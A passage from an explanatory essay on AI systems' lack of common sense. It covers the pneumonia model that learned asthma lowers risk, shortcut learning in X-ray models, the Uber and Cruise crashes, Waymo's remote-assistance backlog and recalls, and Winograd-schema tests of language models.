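All eight models did well. Of the roughly 30 percent of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 percent had died. Over the whole range the team examined, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

The network's advantage looks larger in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the best-known account of the project. Rich Caruana had also worked on the original study. The paper compares models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients, but on a second dataset it scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

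The second comparison comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a study of 2,287 patients that counted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as deaths. The comparison is a little unfair to simple methods. Logistic regression's score fell from 0.83 with 1,200 training patients to 0.77 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. A simple Bayesian model, which treats each finding as separate evidence, scored 0.85. Giving up the network therefore didn't have to reduce accuracy much.

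### The rule and the decision

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two sensible examples: a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk, and a patient with very low blood pressure is at high risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma are at lower risk than others.

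In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients. Doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to more than offset the added risk. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

The two papers from the 1990s don't mention the asthma rule, and the 2015 paper gives no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care, so the explanation depends on what the researchers and doctors knew about hospital practice. The pattern is better established, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a new model on data from the same 14,199 patients.

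The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. The rule program had learned that asthma lowers risk, so the network had surely learned it too. The researchers could have fixed that, perhaps by retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they had no practical way to find out what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The team went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

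### How good treatment looks like low risk

The invented figures below show how this happens.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who would die if treated at home | 30% | 15% |
| Treatment they received | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
| Recorded deaths | 50 (5%) | 1,100 (11%) |
| What a model learns | Lower risk | Higher risk |

The model is trained on who had asthma and who died, but not on how patients were treated or what would have happened if they had been sent home. Logistic regression would give asthma a weight of about −0.85, but the right weight for deciding whom to send home is about +0.89. If a hospital followed the model and sent all 1,000 asthma patients home, 300 of them would die instead of 50.

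Statisticians call the treatment a confounder, because it is linked to asthma and also affects who dies. The result is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold when the model is used. The model correctly estimates patients' risk of dying with the care they usually get, but the doctor needs to know their risk without it. Someone with no medical training who heard that asthma patients rarely die of pneumonia might still ask what the hospital was doing for them.

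More records of the same kind wouldn't help. With ten times as many patients, there would be 500 deaths among 10,000 asthma patients, and the model would only estimate the misleading 5 percent more precisely. In the real data, the network's errors hardly fell after about 3,000 training cases. The model lacked information about asthma patients treated at home, because everyone in the database had been in hospital.

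The researchers knew about this gap. Both papers from the 1990s state the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The best test would be to choose at random which patients to send home, but Cooper and colleagues point out that this would be unethical. The 2005 study helped only in part by including people treated at home. Its network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, but 132 of those had been in hospital, and the researchers had to assume that they would have done equally well at home.

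Ordinary testing doesn't expose the error either. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same care, so the asthma patients among them also tended to survive, and a model scores better if it rates them as low risk. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that such a model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under normal care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The repaired model would probably score slightly worse on the usual test.

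Unlike MYCIN, which failed on a situation that its developers hadn't provided for, this model failed on a routine one. Asthma is common and appeared in the training data, so a system that passes cases to a doctor only when its confidence is low might well have handled these patients itself.

### A model that doctors can read and edit

For their new model, Caruana and colleagues used a generalised additive model, which is a sum of one curve per variable:

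log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The baseline here is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent chance of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds 1 or more to the log-odds. Adding 1 to the baseline gives −1.2, which corresponds to a 23 percent chance. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves can fit the data better. For example, the risk from age is flat until 50 and then rises, most steeply between 66 and 90.

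The researchers also added ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, and doctors could view each of these terms as a coloured map. The full model had 56 terms. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. On this problem, doctors could have a readable model without giving up accuracy.

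A doctor who looks at the asthma graph sees the risk fall where it should rise, and can then delete the term or redraw it. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the overall predictions. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for such edits, calls deletion the conservative choice, because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. In the invented example, deletion moves the weight from −0.85 to zero, about halfway to the right value.

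The graphs also revealed problems nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected this was again because these patients received earlier and more intensive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on this work, adds heart disease to the list. The researchers' worry about what else the 1990s network had learned was apparently justified, since they now believe it had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. They didn't know at the time because the rule program had produced no such rules.

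Experts can supply common sense more easily by checking a model's graphs than by writing it down beforehand, as MYCIN and Cyc required. A lung specialist might never think to tell a computer that asthma is bad for people with pneumonia, but will object at once to a graph that shows the opposite.

Doctors can catch such an error by inspecting the model's graph only if the graph looks wrong. If intensive care had been a little less effective, 13 percent of the asthma patients might have died, compared with 11 percent of the others. The model would then have treated asthma as a slight risk. Few doctors would have objected, although the model would still have badly underestimated the danger of sending these patients home.

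Even when doctors notice an error, they may not know how to correct it. They can't work out from the data how high to draw the asthma line. If they remove asthma from the data and retrain, the model may learn the same pattern from a related variable, such as wheezing. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes adding a variable closely correlated with asthma and retraining, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. That variable could be a record of each patient's treatment. But if every asthma patient went to intensive care and nobody else did, as in the table, no method could separate the effects of asthma and treatment.

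Other oddities are harder to judge. The predicted risk jumps at about age 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently, or perhaps by chance. It also falls for people over 100, of whom there were very few. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports that two less readable models trained on the same patients also contain the odd age pattern, where it is harder to detect. So readable models aren't more prone to such errors, but reading them takes time. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital, and its 3,956 variables were too many for anyone to check every term carefully.

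### Shortcuts in X-rays

Image models have no list of variables to check. Their inputs are pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a doctor.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1 percent of the NIH images. A model trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861.

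A separate model could identify the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, but the model could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

A model's ability to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that another model uses it to diagnose pneumonia. Zech and colleagues tested this by changing how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data:

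| Pneumonia in training data | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the models scored higher on patients from the hospitals they were trained on and lower on patients from other hospitals. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap in the last row is too large to be due to chance.

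Testing at a new hospital can expose this kind of shortcut, but it might not expose the asthma error, because doctors elsewhere probably give asthma patients extra care too. Zech and colleagues give a similar example from imaging. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A model may learn to look for the drain, which works wherever doctors use drains. But patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and still need the diagnosis don't have a drain yet.

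### Whether newer models still do this

Newer models still show signs of the drain shortcut, although the evidence is mixed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older model that scored 0.940 on X-rays with drains but only 0.770 on those without. In the paper's own tests, MedCLIP, which learned from both medical images and text, had a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, but it was also overconfident. However, a program had labelled the drains in the healthy patients' images, and when the researchers checked five of these images, three that were marked as having no drain did contain one. Such errors could hide part of the gap.

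Models for tissue samples also pick up which hospital a sample came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, and found that all of them represented the medical centre to a large extent. When the researchers compared similar images, the type of cancer counted for more than the centre in only one model, Virchow2.

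Hospital information in a model's output may matter less than it seems, because a model can contain a clue without relying on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes this distinction and describes an experiment that removed most of the hospital information from one such model's output. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnosis evidently needed little of that information. The review recommends changing the suspected clue while keeping the medical content the same, then checking whether the prediction changes.

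The closest recent parallel to the asthma case involves heart disease. Low cholesterol can look dangerous in hospital records because doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins to people at high risk, and because serious illness can also lower cholesterol. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, simulated lowering the cholesterol of participants in a study of 6,814 American adults. Ordinary machine-learning models predicted that this would increase the risk of death from heart disease for 46 to 100 percent of the participants, depending on the model.

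Lai and colleagues' remedy is to take the direction and plausible size of each known risk from published research before training the model on any outcomes. With these limits, their model predicted that a standard reduction in cholesterol would cut the risk by 13.5 percent, close to the 14 percent found in randomised trials. Fixing only the direction wasn't enough, because the data favoured the opposite direction so strongly that the weights for six known risk factors, including total cholesterol, ended up at zero in most of the runs. Similarly, if a doctor deletes the asthma term, the model no longer gets the direction of the risk wrong, but it ignores a real danger.

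In this study, the limits also improved accuracy slightly, from an AUC of 0.789 to 0.807. Hardly anyone would infer from such a small difference that the ordinary model had the direction of cholesterol's effect wrong. The method needs good published evidence, which exists for cholesterol but not for every measurement a hospital records.

Researchers are also trying to automate the doctor's part. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tests a language model that queries clinical models and studies their predictions to find deliberately planted flaws. The language model had to report, among other things, any variable whose effect contradicts medical knowledge. This could make it practical to check models that are too large or opaque for a doctor to read. But like a doctor, an auditor that looks for contradictions would have difficulty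 with the 13 percent example, because the model's rule agrees with medical knowledge and only the size of the risk is wrong.

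## Driverless cars in situations their makers did not foresee

Doctors could inspect the pneumonia model before any patient depended on it, but a driverless car encounters unforeseen situations on the road, where it has seconds to react and the nearest person who could help may be hundreds of miles away.

Driverless cars sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software detects nearby objects, sorts them into types, predicts where each one will go and plans a path around them. Engineers train some of this software on examples and write the rest by hand. Investigators have published second-by-second records of two crashes in which this software failed badly.

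### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was going about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact.

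The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and the label largely determined how it predicted the object would move. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. The last column of the table reconstructs what a person watching the road could have worked out.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What an attentive driver could have understood |
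|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Something is out there on the left |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | It is moving towards my side |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Not moving, or along the next lane | It is still crossing, so I should slow down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Not moving, then along the next lane | Someone is walking a bicycle into my lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | I have to brake hard |
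| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | I should have braked already |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, treated the object as new, and fell back on the standard assumption for that type. A driver might mistake a woman with a bicycle for a motorcycle, or not recognize her at all, but would still know that she is the same object that was on the left a second ago and is now closer.

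The software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which is why, according to the NTSB, it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Uber's engineers obviously knew that people cross roads wherever they like. As with MYCIN and the cholera patient, the system lacked relevant knowledge that its builders had.

When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause the software checked the hazard again and the operator could take over, but the software did not warn her that the pause had begun. Afterwards it would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. Any driver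 would have braked hard even then, since a slower impact does less harm. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, it was 243 feet from the point of impact. It needed only about 140 feet to stop from that speed, even with the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The fallback was the operator's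 common sense, which she couldn't use because she wasn't looking at the road.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake fully even when a collision is unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, one of its cars ran over a woman and dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from their two reports. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, which makes findings against the company more credible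 than findings that excuse it.

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

A robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while a pedestrian was crossing its lane in a crosswalk. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk, and most people would slow down even without knowing the law, because a pedestrian might stumble or turn back.

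About five seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. A human driver who saw a woman stranded in front of a moving car would have expected trouble.

The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's camera recorded the collision, but within a second the software had stopped tracking her reliably, and the robotaxi then sped up slightly. A person who had seen the collision would know that she must still be nearby, and at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. If the robotaxi had braked at that instant, it would have missed her, but its software did not order braking until half a second later. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front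 wheel and stopped.

Up to this point the robotaxi had arguably done no worse than the Nissan's human driver, who didn't brake until after hitting her and then fled.

The robotaxi's software had misread the collision as a side impact. The car then made its worst mistake by moving again, about a twentieth of a second after stopping, to pull over to the side of the road. Engineers call such a stopping place a minimal risk condition, although, as Koopman points out, the risk there need not be minimal. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her trapped body made one of its wheels spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have gone on for as much as 100 feet. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time.

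Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and wouldn't have driven on without finding out what had happened. A sense that something was wrong would have been enough to make the driver stop, even without knowing that the woman was under the car, just as it was enough for the lieutenant who pulled his crew out of the living room.

Cruise had staff in Arizona who could have supplied that judgement. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman thinks it should have waited for them. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen not to make it wait because its cars had drawn so much criticism for blocking traffic.

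Regulators suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the company hadn't told them about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned.

Uber's software waited instead of braking, while Cruise's moved the car when it should have kept it still. A rule such as "if in doubt, stay still until a person has looked" would have helped the woman in San Francisco. Waymo's cars later followed roughly this rule at dark traffic lights.

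### How a car asks a person for help

Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote assistants, who advise the cars from an office. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, described its system in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). When a car meets something ambiguous, its software sends a question to a pool of assistants, who don't watch the cars continuously. An assistant with the right training answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool.

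Some of the questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean or still has someone in it. For harder ones, the assistant may suggest a path around an obstacle, but can't steer or brake. Waymo's software keeps driving, can reject the advice, and must avoid collisions by itself, since nobody in an office could respond in time. A senior team in the United States handles crashes and talks to the police.

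Tesla gives its staff more power, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph if everything else has failed. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used this only in training.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the cars depend on this help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number would mean little because its software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before staff respond.

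A remote assistant's answer can decide what a driverless car does, even though the car is formally always in control and can reject the answer. In Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children, then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB (2026).

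Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus, and at least two of the others were ordinary passenger vehicles, so human drivers with common sense broke the law too. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence, because about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. This assistant worked in Michigan, so a missing licence probably wasn't the problem. More likely, the assistant made the mistake because someone who sees a street through cameras for a few seconds, and has to answer a yes-or-no question about it, knows less than a person in the car.

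Having machines hand over difficult cases may not be enough to make them safe. In this case the car detected its own uncertainty, stopped and requested help, as a good system should, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer.

### When many cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, as drivers are supposed to, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked well in smaller power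 cuts.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars to its depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above their usual level, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the remaining cars.

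Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news reports mistakenly described these stops as more than 1,500 stranded cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives Waymo's count of these retrievals as 62.

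*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it before more crews could arrive. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The agency says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

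Remote assistance ran short because one event made many cars uncertain at the same time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The other numbers in this example are invented, since the companies keep the real ones secret. Suppose each answer takes an assistant 20 seconds and each car normally asks one question an hour. During the power cut, 800 of the cars each reach a dark traffic light every two minutes and ask for confirmation each time.

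| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute from the 800 cars | 13 | 400 |
| Requests per minute from the other 2,200 | 37 | 37 |
| Total requests per minute | 50 | 437 |
| Answers 70 assistants can give per minute | 210 | 210 |

On the ordinary evening, the assistants are busy about a quarter of the time. In the power cut, more than 200 cars join the queue in the first minute. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue levels off once each car waits a little over two and a half minutes per light. By then, about 450 of the 800 cars are stopped at any given moment.

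This is still too optimistic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so a car might have been unable to move even after it got its answer. He also suspects that companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle, which would lengthen the delays.

Hiring more people is expensive. In the example, Waymo would need 146 assistants to keep up with requests during the power cut, and they would be idle almost 90 percent of the time on ordinary evenings. Reducing the number of requests works much better. If the cars sent requests at only one dark traffic light in ten, the total would fall to 77 a minute, which the existing staff could easily handle.

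A driver who comes to a second dark traffic light and sees that the shop windows are dark too automatically concludes that the power is out and expects the next light to be dead, so has no need to ask about it. Waymo's cars repeatedly sent the assistants the same question, as if each light had failed separately. Since then, Waymo has introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer questions, and an alert for sudden increases in questions about dead traffic lights.

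Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. He is partly right, because Waymo could have foreseen the backlog and taken cars off the road sooner. But the company needed that many assistants only because its software couldn't infer something obvious to a person.

Any system that passes its uncertain cases to people can send them more than they can handle at once. Staffing normally reflects the average number of requests, which works as long as cases become difficult for unrelated reasons, as most do. But in a hospital, for example, a new scanner could make every image look unfamiliar to the system on the same morning.

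### School buses, floods and police officers

Waymo is by far the largest of these services in the United States, so it has the longest public record of odd failures. Much of that record consists of recalls. For a driverless fleet, a recall mostly means that the company reports a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and updates the cars' software.

School buses have caused the most persistent trouble. American drivers must stop for a bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be about to cross. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus and down its whole left side, close to children who were getting off. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December. By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on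 while a student was crossing the street.

The fix seems not to have been enough. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars in November 2026, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour considerably and had received no citations since March.

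On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into floodwater, which swept it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). The recall that followed covered 3,791 cars. According to the defect report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the software might let a car on faster roads slow down "and then drive into standing water". A sensible driver turns around when they can't tell how deep the water is. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from places that might flood during heavy rain, which is a reasonable precaution but depends on someone predicting where the water will be.

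At the end of November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls of its entire fleet of 4,488 cars on the same day. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and others had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

In several of these cases the car slowed for the water, or stopped for the bus or the officer, and then went on. Failing to notice that something was unusual therefore can't be the whole explanation. A human driver who stops for a school bus knows why, and so knows to wait until the children are out of the road. The public reports don't explain why the cars went on, and the reasons may well differ between defects.

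Waymo handled one collision much better than Cruise had handled its own. In January 2026, a child ran out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her at 17 mph or less while braking. She walked to the kerb. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. After the Cruise crash, Koopman had recommended both waiting before moving the car and calling the emergency services. An ordinary driver might still have gone more slowly past a line of cars outside a school.

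### Odd failures and average safety

Waymo's safety record is very good. In its letter to Markey, the company says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. In San Francisco alone, it reports 88 percent fewer. The Los Angeles Times cites another company figure, based on 170 million miles, that Waymo is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians.

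For every 100 serious crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, Waymo's cars had about 10. This is Waymo's own comparison, but it would take an enormous error to turn a tenfold advantage into a disadvantage. The total already includes any crash in which a car injured someone because its software misinterpreted a strange situation.

A system can therefore have less common sense than any licensed driver and still be safer, because most serious crashes happen when people are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, not in situations that call for much common sense. In the two crashes above, Uber's operator and the driver of the Nissan surely both had enough common sense to know that they shouldn't hit people.

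The average leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as delaying an ambulance or passing a school bus without hitting anyone. Judging the school-bus violations fairly would require knowing how often human drivers commit them per mile, but the regulators' announcements don't include that comparison.

It is also too early to draw conclusions about deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year over roughly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about one death for every 80 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused only one or two deaths in the 127 million miles that Waymo's figure covers, so a single bad accident could change the comparison completely.

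Odd failures by machines also differ from human ones because every car runs much the same software. One person driving into a flood would be little evidence about other drivers, but after a Waymo car did so, regulators estimated that all 3,791 cars had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Waymo sent every car an interim update by the end of the same day, while no one can correct thousands of human drivers overnight. The school-bus violations continued after the first recall, however, so a quick repair may not be a complete one.

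According to the figures, Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on ordinary trips, even with odd failures included. The figures are much weaker evidence of how the cars would do in a disaster that affects the whole fleet at once, since 127 million miles of mostly normal driving include very few such disasters. San Francisco's officials are worried about a large earthquake, in which the power could fail while fires break out and people try to leave. Smith adds that if the wireless networks failed too, the cars couldn't reach a remote assistant. Waymo's fleet has grown by about half since February 2026, so more cars would now need help in such an emergency.

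## Tests of everyday reasoning, from Winograd schemas to SimpleBench

A language model learns from a wide range of human writing, while the software in a driverless car learns mostly from roads, so the language model has a much better chance of picking up ordinary knowledge. Researchers have tried to measure how much it picks up with short questions that almost anyone can answer. Early programs did little better than guessing. The best models now score about as well as people on the written tests, but researchers disagree about what this means.

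### The trophy and the suitcase

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", readers know at once that "it" is the trophy. If the last word were "small", "it" would be the suitcase. Researchers use the term Winograd schema for a pair of sentences like this, in which a difference of a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who wrote in 1972 about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it.

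In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed these sentences as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They objected that a chatbot can do well on the Turing test by joking and dodging questions. A schema has one right answer, and a computer can mark it.

A program sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A simple trick, such as always picking the noun nearest the pronoun, gives the same answer to both sentences, so it is right half the time. The designers also tried to avoid sentences that a program could solve by word association. They advised against "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because racecars are associated with speed, and suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

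Without such clues, they thought, a program could beat guessing only by working out what was going on. It would have to know, for example, that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. They expected the winner to have a store of common-sense knowledge and methods for reasoning with it, as Cyc was meant to have. But if statistics from large amounts of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it".

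Statistical methods worked better. A language model can assign a probability to any piece of text, and Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used this to answer the schemas. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate noun and chose the sentence the model gave the higher probability.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Trinh and Le calculated it in two ways, which these invented figures illustrate. In this example, all the other words are equally likely in both readings.

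| | "It" is the trophy | "It" is the suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this noun after "because" | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of "big" after "is too" | 20% | 10% |
| The two multiplied | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Chance of "small" after "is too" | 5% | 30% |

Full scoring counts every word. It wrongly picks the suitcase here, since "the suitcase" is more likely than "the trophy" to follow "because". Partial scoring counts only the words after the noun, so it picks the trophy, which scores 20 percent against 10 percent for the suitcase. When the last word is "small", it picks the suitcase, which scores 30 percent against 5 percent for the trophy. Partial scoring generally did better in Trinh and Le's experiments.

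Trinh and Le also looked for the words that had decided the models' answers, by dividing each word's probability in the correct reading by its probability in the wrong one. In 97 of 133 cases, the word that distinguishes the two sentences, such as "big", was among the two words with the highest ratios. They took this as a sign that the models had a good grasp of common sense. The result shows that the models were responding to the right word, but a crude association between suitcases and smallness could also produce it.

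### From guessing to near-human scores

The only competition based on the challenge took place in 2016. The best program got 58 percent in the first round, so the organisers awarded no prizes and cancelled the second round, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two years later, Trinh and Le combined 14 language models and got 63.7 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November 2019, the best score was 90.1 percent. People get about 95 percent, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

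Researchers had meanwhile built a harder successor, WinoGrande. Paid members of the public wrote its roughly 44,000 questions, and a program removed many that contained statistical clues. People answered 94 percent of the questions correctly, and the best early model answered 79.1 percent. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) report in *WinoWhat* that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, got 87.5 percent.

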